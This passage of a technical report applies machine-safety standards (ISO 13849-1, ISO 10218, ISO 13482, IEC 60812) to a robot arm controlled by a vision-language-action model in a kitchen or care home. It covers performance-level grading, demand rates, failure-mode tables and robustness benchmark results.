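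- **Avoidance.** P1 means that a person can escape under certain conditions, P2 that escape is scarcely possible. The answer depends on how fast the event develops, how much room there is to withdraw, and how well people know the machine.

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | PLr |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | P1 | a |
| S1 | F1 | P2 | b |
| S1 | F2 | P1 | b |
| S1 | F2 | P2 | c |
| S2 | F1 | P1 | c |
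| S2 | F1 | P2 | d |
| S2 | F2 | P1 | d |
| S2 | F2 | P2 | e |

Changing the exposure or avoidance answer moves the required reliability by one grade. Changing the severity answer moves it by two, so a dispute about severity matters as much as disputes about the other two combined.

The analyst answers the questions as if the safety function being assessed did not exist. Otherwise, the protection expected from a light curtain would lower the risk estimate, and the lower estimate would then justify a less reliable light curtain. The analyst does take fixed fences and rounded edges into account, because they work even if the control system fails.

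The graph has no branch for the likelihood of the hazardous event and assumes that the event will happen. However, ISO 13849-1 allows the analyst to lower the result by one grade if there is good reason to consider the event unlikely. Developers who trust their model will want to use this allowance.

### What the grades mean in failures per hour

PFHd is the average frequency of dangerous failures of a safety function, per hour. Each grade corresponds to a band of PFHd.

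| PL | PFHd (per hour) | SIL | Continuous running per dangerous failure, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 years |

A performance level requires more than a low PFHd. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the other factors: the category (the architecture and its redundancy), the mean time to a dangerous failure of each channel, the diagnostic coverage (the fraction of dangerous failures that the system detects), and the resistance to common causes that disable both channels at once. The system must also meet the requirements against systematic failure.

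For a function built from several devices, the designer adds up their PFHd values. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each safety function of the company's arms, all at PL d. If an integrator adds a laser scanner with 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and a safety controller with 0.2 × 10⁻⁷, the total is less than 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, still within the band for PL d. The sum excludes the camera and the VLA because the scanner stops the arm without them.

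### Robot classes and default levels in ISO 10218

Before the 2025 edition, ISO 10218 had a blanket requirement for PL d with category 3, a two-channel architecture in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition has different provisions in each part, which are easy to confuse.

Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer and sets levels according to the robot's class. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Class I robot has a manipulator mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. Its safety functions need PL b or SIL 1. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II and needs PL d or SIL 2. The example arm has a moving mass of 20 kg, so it would remain in Class II even if its maker slowed it to 250 mm/s. Part 1 also has a normative Annex C, which sets out each safety function, what triggers it and what it must achieve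 (ISO, 2025).

Part 2 is for the integrator, and its levels depend on the function. Its own Annex C, also normative, is a separate table of performance requirements for the finished application. IBF Solutions gives an extract:

| Function in Part 2 | Status | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Conditional | PL d or SIL 2 |
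| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | Mandatory | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop has the lowest grade in the extract. It depends on somebody noticing the danger and reaching the button, so designers treat it as a supplement to the main protection. An integrator who applied Part 1's Class II level to everything would set too high a requirement for the emergency stop circuit.

Hartmann and colleagues call these levels binding minimums, not defaults. Both descriptions can be correct if the binding annex lets a designer depart from the levels after a fuller risk assessment. ISO's contents list for Part 2 (2025) also includes an informative annex with an example of how to determine PLr. The integrator should treat the table as binding unless the file contains that fuller assessment.

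The architecture requirement has also loosened. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), two specialists at the automation company KEBA described three options in the draft at the time: PL d with category 3, SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault, or SIL 2 with a PFHd below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷. They asked whether the last option might lead to single-channel safety systems in robotics. The scanner and arm above would together meet that option's PFHd limit, with little margin for another device.

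### What ISO 13482 requires in the kitchen

The required reliability levels for the kitchen arm need to come from ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014). The standard adopts the approach of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 and gives the required safety performance in clause 6.1. Further clauses cover stopping, speed, force, workspace limits and environmental sensing.

In the draft that preceded the 2014 edition, the committee set minimum performance levels (PL) by type of robot and, where the potential for harm differed, by subtype. In the draft table for person carriers, which Jacobs reproduces, a small, slow carrier on which one passenger stands needed PL c for its protective stop and speed control, while larger or fully autonomous carriers needed PL e. Both kinds needed PL d for the emergency stop. These draft figures do not apply to a kitchen arm, whose maker has to work from the published clause and the closest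 type, the mobile servant. They show, however, that a service robot can need a higher level than the PL d usual for industrial robots.

ISO (2019) observed in its guidance on the 2014 edition that manufacturers were tending to produce more low-risk robots. The guidance included worked examples of a high-risk and a low-risk mobile servant robot.

The draft second edition (ISO, 2024) has much more on the subject. It includes separate subclauses on determining severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance, a 17-page normative annex on performance requirements, and an informative annex with a worked example of deriving PLr or SIL. Until ISO publishes the final text, the maker can use the draft to check a grade but can't claim conformity with it.

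### Three hazards, two assessors

A packer at the bench reaches for a carton and the robot arm hits the packer's hand at 1.0 m/s. One assessor expects a bruise (S1), notes that packers reach in every minute or so (F2), and thinks a trained adult can usually pull back (P1). These ratings give a required performance level of PL b.

Another assessor points out that the hand may be resting against the carton, in which case a finger could break. ISO 13849-1 lists bruises as an example of S1 and amputation as an example of S2, and fractures fall between the two. IEC 62061 counts a broken limb as irreversible, which supports S2 and a result of PL d. The assessor might also dispute that the person could avoid the arm, since it travels 25 cm in the quarter second a person needs to react. Choosing P2 for this reason raises the result to PL e.

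Part 2 sets a default of PL d for a protective stop, which resolves most of this disagreement. The assessor who arrived at PL b would need the fuller assessment to justify a level below d. If the other assessor still arrives at PL e, it is better to ask why the arm has to move at 1.0 m/s beside a packer.

**Clamping of a resident's arm.** The robot's elbow traps a resident's forearm against a wall cupboard. Both assessors choose S2 because the resident's thin skin can tear and brittle bones can break. ISO warned in 2014 that no complete, internationally recognised pain or injury limits existed for impacts. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has contact limits for 29 body regions, but they apply to workplaces where the operators are working adults. Both assessors also choose P2, because a clamped person cannot pull free.

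They differ over exposure. One chooses F2, which gives PL e, because residents stand at the counter for much of the day. The other calculates that the robot fetches something ten times in a 12-hour day and moves for 30 seconds each time. Residents are then exposed for five minutes a day, less than 1% of the time, and about once every 72 minutes, so F1 applies and the result is PL d. The second answer is better supported, but only while the robot makes ten trips a day. If residents ask for something every ten minutes, F2 applies and the result is PL e.

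If the arm's own stopping function reaches only PL d, as on the Universal Robots arms, a better scanner will not raise the whole chain to PL e. Removing the trap is usually easier. A mechanical stop that always leaves 120 mm between the robot's elbow and the cupboard, the minimum gap for a human arm in ISO 13854, does this without any electronics.

The robot could tip a pan holding two litres of soup as it passes a resident and scald them. An interlock on the hob doesn't remove this hazard, because the pan stays hot after the hob is off. One assessor chooses S2, F1 because the robot makes only two trips a day, and P2 because the resident has almost no time to move away. This gives PL d. Another assessor assumes that a member of staff keeps residents back, chooses P1 and gets PL c. That assumption may not hold for an agency worker on a first shift, and a rule that staff may forget is weak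 support for P1.

The risk graph gives the required performance level for a safety function, but it can't be used to choose the function. In this case, a protective stop at PL d would halt the arm reliably but might throw the soup over the resident. The function that needs this performance level may instead be one that prevents the arm from lifting anything hot while somebody is within reach.

| Hazard | One assessor | PLr | Another assessor | PLr |
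|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blow to a packer's hand | S1, F2, P1 | b | S2, F2, P1 | d |
| Clamping of a resident's forearm | S2, F2, P2 | e | S2, F1, P2 | d |
| Scald from a carried pan | S2, F1, P2 | d | S2, F1, P1 | c |

Competent assessors will sometimes disagree because the graph requires a yes-or-no answer to questions of degree. The file should therefore give the reason for each letter along with the final grade, since a reviewer can do little with "PL d" alone but can check "ten trips a day" against the robot's log.

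### Why a good model does not lower the grade

A developer may object that these grades do not reflect how well the model performs. If tests show that only one action chunk in 1,000 contains a dangerous motion, the developer could ask for the one-grade reduction that ISO 13849-1 allows for unlikely events.

The example arm executes one chunk per second, or 3,600 an hour, so this error rate means 3.6 dangerous commands an hour. Under IEC 61508, if a controller's failures place demands on a safety function and the controller was not developed as a safety-related system, its maker may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Even a claim of 10⁻⁵ needs support from operating experience, a recognised reliability analysis or industry data. For the example arm, that limit is equivalent to one dangerous chunk in 360 million.

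The measured rate is also an average over the test scenes. Because a model's failures are systematic, it may fail every time with a particular mug on a particular counter. In HazardArena, for example, π0's results varied widely between scenes. Accident records from comparable machines could support a claim of low probability, but a retrained model may no longer be comparable with its predecessor. Demonstrating a very low failure rate by testing instead takes an impractical number of hours.

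IEC 62061 scores the probability of the hazardous event separately. Its guidance is to start from "very high" and lower the score only for positive reasons, such as a well-defined application. It is hard to call an application well defined when the robot accepts any typed sentence. ISO's guidance on ISO 13482 also leaves the manufacturer fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions, so a low estimate does not transfer the risk to the user.

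### Frequent and rare demands

Each dangerous command from the model is a demand on the safety function that should stop it. IEC 61508 distinguishes low-demand functions, which act at most once a year, from high-demand functions, which act more often, and continuous-mode functions, which keep the machine safe as part of normal operation. The standard grades low-demand functions by their probability of failing when needed; SIL 2 means between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100. It grades high-demand and continuous-mode functions by their failure rate per hour, as in the table of bands above.

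The reason for the distinction becomes clear from a calculation. Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures, T the time between tests of the function, and D the rate of demands. The rate H at which a demand meets a failed function is approximately:

- H ≈ D · λ · T / 2 when demands are rare compared with tests;
- H ≈ λ when demands are frequent.

As an example, a safety function on a continuously running robot has a failure rate of λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and is tested once a year. With one demand in ten years, a demand occurs while the function is failed only about once in 4,600 years, because a technician usually finds the fault at the yearly test first. With 3.6 demands an hour, the next demand comes about 17 minutes after the failure, long before the test, so practically every failure leads to an unprotected dangerous motion, about once in 228 years.

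If the developer makes the model ten times better, the next demand comes within three hours instead of 17 minutes, but the result is still once in 228 years. At these rates, improving the model does nothing to offset unreliable safety hardware, which is another reason not to accept less reliable hardware in exchange for a better model.

Overlooking the demand rate leads to two mistakes. The first is assuming that a component certified to SIL 2 for low demand, perhaps from the process industry, provides SIL 2 on a robot. The second is testing a category 2 function, which has a single channel with automatic self-tests, too rarely. ISO 13849-1 generally expects these tests to run at least 100 times as often as the demands, unless the system tests itself on each demand and can still make the machine safe in time. At 3.6 demands an hour, the function would have to test itself at least every 10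 seconds.

The model's error rate still affects the residual risk, because a safety function that works perfectly may not detect every danger. If the function's coverage, the share of dangerous situations it can detect and stop, is 99%, then 1% of 3.6 demands an hour gets through, or about one every 28 hours. A hardware failure every 228 years is negligible by comparison. Lowering the model's error rate reduces the number of dangerous situations that get through in direct proportion, so the estimate of residual risk should include the error rate and the evidence for it.

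### Grading harm that does not come from force

The risk graph was developed for hazards such as presses, saws and moving arms, and some of its parameters are hard to apply when the hazard is bleach in a glass. Exposure normally means time spent near the machine, but someone could drink from the glass an hour after the arm has stopped. Avoidance normally means pulling a hand away, but here it means noticing the smell. Severity depends on the person, since traces of peanut on a plate are harmless to most residents but could kill one who is allergic.

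Poisoning still counts as harm under ISO 12100, so the analyst can keep the scale and reword its questions. For the bleach, severity is the worst credible injury to a foreseeable user (S2). Exposure depends on how often the arm serves drinks and how long they stay within reach (F2 in a busy kitchen). Avoidance depends on whether the person would recognise the mistake in time, which gives P2 for a resident with dementia and perhaps P1 for a packer at the bench. These ratings give PL e in the kitchen and PL d at the bench, if drinks are served as often there.

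A more serious objection is that this method puts nearly every semantic hazard in S2. Poisoning, fire and allergy can all kill, so their PLr values cluster between c and e and no longer help analysts set priorities. IEC 62061 helps a little because it has four severity levels, but death is in the top level there too. Analysts can rank the hazards separately by how often users are likely to trigger them, as long as they don't use the ranking to lower PLr.

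The robot classes in ISO 10218-1 don't help estimate the risk of a robot carrying out a harmful task. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) explains that Class I robots face lighter requirements because their lower force and speed should make them less hazardous. This reasoning is sensible for collisions, but a Class I arm can still hand someone a glass of bleach.

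The largest difficulty is meeting the required performance level once it has been set. There is no obvious device that would meet PL e for "do not serve bleach", because recognising bleach generally takes the same kind of learned perception that made the mistake. The committee behind ISO 13482 met a similar problem with collision avoidance. A footnote in the early draft table for person carriers required PL e of the control system but noted that the sensing might not achieve it, in which case the maker had to reduce the sensors' systematic limits as far as reasonably practicable. The footnote is a useful precedent for admitting such a gap, but it does not justify claiming PL e when the sensing falls short.

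The analyst can often replace the semantic function with a physical one. For example, "do not serve bleach" can become "do not run unless the chemicals cupboard is locked", which an engineer can build from switches and relays to whatever reliability the risk graph requires. There is no similar interlock for peanuts in food. Unless the kitchen can keep peanuts out altogether, the safer choice is to exclude serving a resident with a peanut allergy from the robot's intended use and have staff bring that resident's plate.

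## Failure-mode analysis from camera to motor

The risk graph starts with an injury and is used to determine how reliable the protection against it must be. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts instead with the parts of the machine, asks how each could fail, and traces how each failure could affect people nearby. For the example arm, this should show where dangerous commands come from and which of them a safety function must stop.

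### How an FMEA works

*Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (IEC 60812, 2018) describes the method for hardware, software and processes, including human action. The standard is generic and gives no specific guidance for safety applications, so a robot analyst has to connect the FMEA results to the hazard list.

The encoder that measures the angle of the arm's elbow is a simple example. The analyst begins with its function and the performance it needs. It must report the angle to within 0.01° every millisecond. A failure mode is a way the part can fail, here a reading that freezes at its last value. The cause may be a broken wire or a failed chip. The local effect is that the controller keeps receiving the same angle and drives the motor harder. The end effect is that the elbow swings and traps a resident's forearm against the cupboard. A second encoder on the other side of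 the gearbox allows the failure to be detected, because its reading soon differs from the first. The analyst then judges how important the failure is and decides what to do about it.

The analyst can calculate a failure rate for a part like this. Suppose the encoder fails once in a million hours, half of its failures are dangerous, and the comparison with the second encoder detects 90% of those. Undetected dangerous failures then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which the designer can add to the PFHd of the safety function that uses the encoder.

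Fujiu, Okazaki and colleagues (2025) point out in *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* that FMEA aims to cover everything and therefore tends to record short causal chains, while finding the root cause of a factory fault typically means asking "why" about five times. With a VLA, the analyst can trace fewer steps. If the gripper closes on a hand, the first "why" leads to an action chunk and the second to a network with billions of parameters. After that, the analyst can look for causes only in the network's training or its connection to the robot.

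### Ten failure modes of the example arm

The numbers in brackets refer to the ten hazards listed for the arm earlier.

| No. | Function | Failure mode | Possible cause | Local effect | End effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera delivers a clear image | Blinded | Steam, glare, covered lens | Model works from what remains visible | Arm strikes someone (1) | Brightness and sharpness check |
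| 2 | Camera stays where it was | Miscalibrated | Cleaner bumps the mount | Objects appear displaced | Poor grip, falling load (3) | Fixed marker in the image |
| 3 | Model takes account of people | Person missed | Unusual posture, few people in the training data | Motion passes through occupied space | Blow or trapped hand (1, 2) | Separate laser scanner |
| 4 | Model finds the right object | Wrong object | Similar bottles, label turned away | Gripper takes the bleach | Poisoning (6) | Barcode, if visible |
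| 5 | Model follows the instruction | Instruction misread or ignored | Ambiguous words, habit from training | Arm does a familiar task instead | Wrong food or product (6, 8) | User confirms the request |
| 6 | Model chooses suitable steps | Infeasible or unsafe plan | Missing step, wrong order | Arm lifts a pan before its path is clear | Scald (5) | Reach check, but none for meaning |
| 7 | Software converts outputs to motion | Wrong scale or coordinate frame | Settings from another robot | Motion too long or in the wrong direction | Arm strikes someone (1) | Slow test move after each update |
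| 8 | Chunk matches the current scene | Stale chunk | Hand arrives just after an image | Arm continues as if the hand were absent | Arm strikes someone (1) | Separate laser scanner |
| 9 | Computer delivers chunks on time | Delayed inference | Overheating, competing software | Arm runs out of commands | Stop with a hot pan, or uncontrolled motion (1, 5) | Timer |
| 10 | Drive follows its command | Drive fault | Failed encoder or transistor | Joint moves differently from the command | Trapped arm (2) | Second encoder, brake |

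Small errors early in the chain can become large ones at the gripper. If a conventional program uses a formula to convert image positions into arm positions, a 2° camera tilt shifts the computed position of an object 1.2 m away by about 4 cm. An end-to-end model has no such formula, so engineers can only determine the tilt's effect by testing.

Row 7 is easy to overlook because each piece of software may be working as designed. Models commonly produce numbers on a standard scale, and a settings file converts them into distances. If the file comes from a robot whose motions were twice as large, every arm movement doubles. If the file has the axes rotated by 30°, a half-metre reach ends about 26 cm from its target. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) add in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that even the correct displacement may not produce the same physical behaviour on another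 robot, because a different gripper touches objects differently.

Rows 8 and 9 both concern time but need different remedies. A chunk can be stale even when everything runs on schedule, which accounts for the 1.2 m of travel calculated earlier. Delayed inference, however, is a fault. If inference takes 0.6 s instead of 0.2 s, the current chunk ends 0.4 s before the next one is ready. The arm then either stops or continues at its last speed for another 40 cm, depending on the controller's programming.

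Deliberate manipulation belongs in the cause column of several FMEA rows. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks through the images, the instruction, the joint readings and the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes to the input can mislead the neural networks these robots use. Unlike dirt or glare, an attacker can choose the moment and the scene in which the failure does most harm, so an estimate of how often the cause occurs by chance has little value.

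### What tests show about camera, layout and light

The largest body of evidence for rows 1 to 5 comes from simulated tests based on LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks on which many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one thing at a time in these tasks, such as the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the layout of objects, the wording of the instruction or the light, and its benchmark has 10,030 variants. The table gives success rates in percent for three of its models and two from October 2026. One of those two is ABot-M0, which *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested without retraining it for the changes. The other, from *ΔWAM* (2026), is a newer type of model that also learns to predict how a scene will change.

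| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Wording | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 79.5 | 88.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 10.4 | 38.7 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 | 85.0 |
| ABot-M0 (Ma and colleagues) | 65.7 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 94.9 |
| *ΔWAM* | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 | 91.2 | 86.8 |

With nothing changed, the three older models succeeded in 94% to 97% of runs, and the model in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 98.2%. Better methods seem able to largely remove the weakness to changes in starting pose. Changes in camera position and layout have been harder to overcome. *StellaVLA* (2026), which gives the model a structured demonstration of the task, improved success by 23.5 points when the camera moved but by only 0.1 point when the objects moved.

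Fei and colleagues found that for several models, including π0, adding unfamiliar objects hardly affected success, while moving the target object reduced it sharply. They conclude that the models had partly memorised where things are. In the kitchen, this suggests that the arm could reach for the mug's usual place when a resident's hand is there instead.

They also replaced camera images with black frames. With every camera black, success fell almost to zero. With only the scene camera black, three models that also had a wrist camera still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. This is a problem for row 1, because an arm that has lost its view of the room may keep working. The designer therefore cannot rely on a blinded camera to stop the arm and should add an explicit check of image quality.

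Lighting is less of a problem in most recent results. *RoboLab* (2026), a high-fidelity simulation, found 90% to 100% success across changes in shadow and colour and a 500-fold change in intensity. The models it tested depended on the exact position of the wrist camera but were less affected by changes to the external one. The camera that needs the firmer mount may therefore vary with the model, so the maker has to test both.

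Tests on real robots are smaller. *WLA³* (2026) reports six tasks on an AgiBot G1 robot with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds. The new model succeeded in 81.9% of runs, 15.7 percentage points more than π0.5. Clutter may matter more on real tables than in simulation. In *StageCraft* (2026), researchers added one to five objects around the task, some of them in the way. When a vision-language model decided how to rearrange the scene, the success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points. This supports the earlier advice to control what stands on the counter.

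*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models in more than 800 episodes on real hardware, but each model tried each variant of a task only once. ACT, a small model without language input, succeeded in 18% of runs in familiar conditions (about nine of 50) and 8% in unfamiliar ones (about three of 40). These are too few runs to say much about the difference.

For the maker's own tests, a physical quantity is more useful than a label such as "poor light". *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured the light at the camera, recording its training data at about 500 lux and running its main comparison at 117 to 394 lux. A kitchen file could also state a tested range in lux, and an inexpensive light sensor could enforce it.

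None of the LIBERO scenes contains a person, so these results give almost no evidence for row 3. They also measure task completion rather than injuries, so a model that stops in an unfamiliar scene scores the same as one that knocks a kettle off the counter.

### Words, plans and timing

High success with reworded instructions can be misleading. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and it performed about as well as before on one group of tasks, with a clear loss only on long ones. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models often went for the original object. The models had been robust to rewording largely because the instructions had little effect on their actions.

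In an experiment on a real arm, by contrast, changing the instruction affected performance. In *Think Only When Needed* (2026), π0.5 had to stand a white object upright in a green tray. The only change was that another component resolved the instruction before it reached the model. Successes rose from 79 out of 150 to 118 out of 150, with gains of 22 to 32 percentage points in each of three scenes. A model can evidently be too sensitive to phrasing in one setting and ignore the words in another. Row 5 therefore needs two tests for each kitchen scene, one that rewords the request and one that makes a different request.

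There is less direct evidence on plans. *StageCraft* found that its best vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed its prompt 95% of the time over three real tasks. If a planner departed from its instructions at one step in 20, and the errors were independent, it would complete a ten-step task without a departure only about 60% of the time. A plan that follows the prompt can also be unsafe, as HazardArena's openly dangerous instructions showed.

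The design of *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) is worth copying for stale chunks. The paper compares three runs of the same task: one without a change, one with a change during the motion, and one with the same change present from the start. If the arm fails only when the change comes midway, the new scene itself is not too difficult for the model, and the maker should look at how soon new images affect the motion. If the arm also fails when the change is present from the start, faster updates will not help much.

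### Do different models fail in recognisable ways?

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) studied the motion commands that models produced instead of changing the input. It covers 450 simulated episodes with three types of model. VQ-BeT chooses among learned pieces of motion, Diffusion Policy refines random numbers into a smooth path, and ACT generates action chunks. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a block into position on a plane, and ACT passed a cube between two robot arms.

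Gupta calculated several properties of the motion in each run and used AUROC to measure how well each separated failures from successes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The share of moments at which joints reversed direction separated them best, with an AUROC of 0.93 for VQ-BeT, 0.79 for Diffusion Policy and 0.91 for ACT. Jerk, a measure of abrupt changes in acceleration, gave 0.88, 0.41 and 0.69 in the same order, and violations of a speed limit gave 0.69, 0.41 and 0.52.

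VQ-BeT tended to fail with jerky back-and-forth motion, while Diffusion Policy moved smoothly and then stalled. ACT failed in 38% of its runs without a limit on its commands, and Gupta found that most of these failures were wrong actions that looked physically valid. These results are useful for an FMEA because they link how a model generates motion to how its failures appear. A maker who replaces one type of model with another should expect to revise the list of failure modes.

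Speed limits can still be useful, because they reduce the force of a blow whether or not the task succeeds. Gupta measured something different, which is whether speed predicts a failed task. The study also covers a narrow range of models. It includes neither OpenVLA nor a flow-matching model such as π0, and *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* notes that ACT and Diffusion Policy take no language input. Gupta calculated the scores over whole episodes, so they do not show how early a warning would come. The later discussion of run-time checks covers whether such signals can work while the robot is running.

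### Can the learned chain be divided into parts?

To carry out an FMEA, the analyst must be able to divide the machine into elements, each with a function and a standard of performance. This is possible for a robot with fixed skills, because a call such as `pick(mug)` separates the planner from the motion program. Anyone can tell whether the call names the right object, and the motion program receives nothing else from the planner. If the robot brings the wrong item, the analyst can check the log to see whether the planner's call named that item.

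A VLA removes this boundary. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a modern robot into seven components, including perception, planning and a policy that chooses actions. A language model normally serves as the planning component, but a VLA spans both planning and policy. An analyst might still treat the network's image encoder, language model and action generator as the elements to analyse, because they look like a ready-made list.

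Nobody can specify the encoder's correct output for a mug, so the analyst cannot say when the encoder has failed or fill in the next column of the form, the local effect. For an end-to-end model, rows 3 to 6 of the table therefore describe four ways a single element can go wrong. These rows can still suggest tests, but engineers cannot assign each failure to a separate part and improve that part alone.

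Some newer designs again separate planning from motion generation. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a high-level planner and a separate, compact network that generates motion. Rewordings of an instruction never reach the motion network. On LIBERO-Plus, changes in light, background and image noise reduced the model's success rate by at most 1.6 points. But moving the camera reduced it from 88.6% to 9.8%, and a new layout reduced it to 67.3%.

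The boundary therefore helps with some failures more than others. The analyst can treat the planner as an element, inspect its output and test it by itself for wording errors, but this division helps little with geometric errors. A readable plan in a model such as π0.5 needs the same scrutiny because it influences the motion without bounding it. The analyst can check this influence simply by keeping the image fixed and changing only the plan. The boundary has some value if the motion changes as it should in many scenes, but if the motion hardly changes, the plan does little more than describe it.

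### Lists, rates and independence

An FMEA also requires a list of failure modes. A planner with 12 skills and 80 objects has at most 960 skill-object combinations to review, and it can fail by choosing the wrong one, choosing none, repeating one or putting several in the wrong order. There is no comparable list for the inside of a VLA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an FMEA for AI that covers data, models, tools and the surrounding organisation, and finds that each cause contributes to failures at more than one level. For example, one greasy lens could appear in rows 1, 3 and 4 of the arm's table.

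The assumption that causes have rates fails for both kinds of robot wherever a trained model makes the choice. *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) suggests reading the rate from test accuracy, so that a model with 94% accuracy fails about 6% of the time. This works only while the scenes in use resemble those in the test. π0 succeeds in 94.2% of ordinary LIBERO runs, so it fails in 5.8%. If staff nudge the arm so that one run in ten starts from an unfamiliar pose, where π0 fails 94% of the time, the overall failure rate rises to 0.9 × 5.8% + 0.1 × 94% = 14.6%, even though the model is unchanged. The file should record the condition ("fails from most other starting poses") instead of a single percentage.

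Independence fares no better. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes over 2,000 trials. If S₀ is the success rate without changes and S₁ and S₂ are the rates with one change each, independence in their sense predicts a rate with both of

S₁₂ = S₁ · S₂ / S₀

The success rate was 97.1% without changes, 56.4% with a moved camera and 75.8% with a noisy image. If the two disturbances acted independently, the success rate with both would be about 44%. In tests of paired disturbances, success was consistently lower than independence predicted. An analyst who tests one disturbance at a time and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate how often the robot succeeds when disturbances combine. Several can plausibly occur together, as in a kitchen at dusk with a bumped camera and a steamy lens.

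A second copy of the model also gives little protection, since it will tend to make the same mistake from the same image. The robot with fixed skills has an advantage because it can use a conventional check that rejects positions outside the work area. This check does not share the planner's training, so the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The advantage is smaller if both take the object's position from the same camera.

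### Analysis at the interfaces that remain

A VLA may have no useful internal boundaries, but its inputs (images, an instruction and joint readings) and its output (an action chunk) are clearly defined. The analyst can therefore treat the whole VLA as one element and describe its failures by how the output deviates from an acceptable chunk. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarised an earlier version of this approach, "hazard contribution modes", which classifies the ways a learned component's outputs can lead to a hazardous state.

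| Deviation | Reference for the example arm | Can a conventional check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | Tool speed above 1.0 m/s | Yes, from the joint encoders |
| Too far | Path leaves the approved work area | Yes, from the joint encoders |
| Too late | Next chunk missing when the current one ends | Yes, with a timer |
| Frozen | No movement for 2 s during a task | Yes, but it cannot tell whether stopping was right |
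| Oscillating | Joints reverse direction repeatedly | Partly, with a threshold from tests of this model |
| Wrong target | Gripper approaches an object nobody asked for | Generally not |

This list is short and does not depend on how the network works. After retraining the model, the developer can keep the same classes and only has to renew the evidence for them. Each class also leads to an end effect. For example, "frozen" is harmless when the gripper is holding a mug, but it keeps a person trapped when the robot is pressing their forearm against the cupboard.

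Engineers should treat the inputs similarly, by specifying acceptable limits for the light level, the image's sharpness and age, and the camera's position. They can check each of these without any learned software. For instance, a marker painted on the counter should always appear within a few pixels of the same place. If it does not, the camera has moved or something is blocking the view.

The approach stops working at the last row of the table. A chunk that fetches bleach can be as smooth, slow and timely as one that fetches water, and Gupta accepts that checks that look only at the actions cannot detect a valid motion toward a wrong target. The interface analysis therefore covers the physical hazards fairly well but leaves most of the semantic ones unaddressed. It also has no class for a chunk that correctly carries out a dangerous request, because nothing has failed in that case.

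### A separate FMEA for training

A trained network's failures come largely from its data and training, so it makes sense to analyse that work as a process. IEC 60812 includes an annex on process FMEA, a form familiar from manufacturing, which analyses steps such as spraying paint. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply it to machine learning. They divide the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the field, and use guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to find what could go wrong at each. They note that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, recommends a process FMEA for training but gives little guidance on how to do one.

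Applied to the example arm, part of the form might look like this:

| Step | What could go wrong | Result in the kitchen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request data | Nobody asks for scenes with people at the counter | Model misses a person | Derive requests from the hazard list |
| Collect data | Every demonstration starts from the same pose | Failures after staff move the arm | Vary and record the starting pose |
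| Preprocess data | Motions keep another robot's scale | Movements too long or too short | Replay samples slowly on the arm |
| Validate model | Test scenes come from the training recordings | Results look too good | Separate team records new scenes on site |
| Deploy model | New weights run with an old settings file | Wrong scale or direction | Release both as one package and keep the last version |
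| Analyse feedback | Staff do not report near misses | Nobody notices a decline | Log every stop and review it weekly |

Schmitt and colleagues also advise against letting the deployed model keep learning, because it could acquire behaviour that nobody has validated. This is sound advice for a care home, even though it means the arm cannot adapt to a new kettle by itself.

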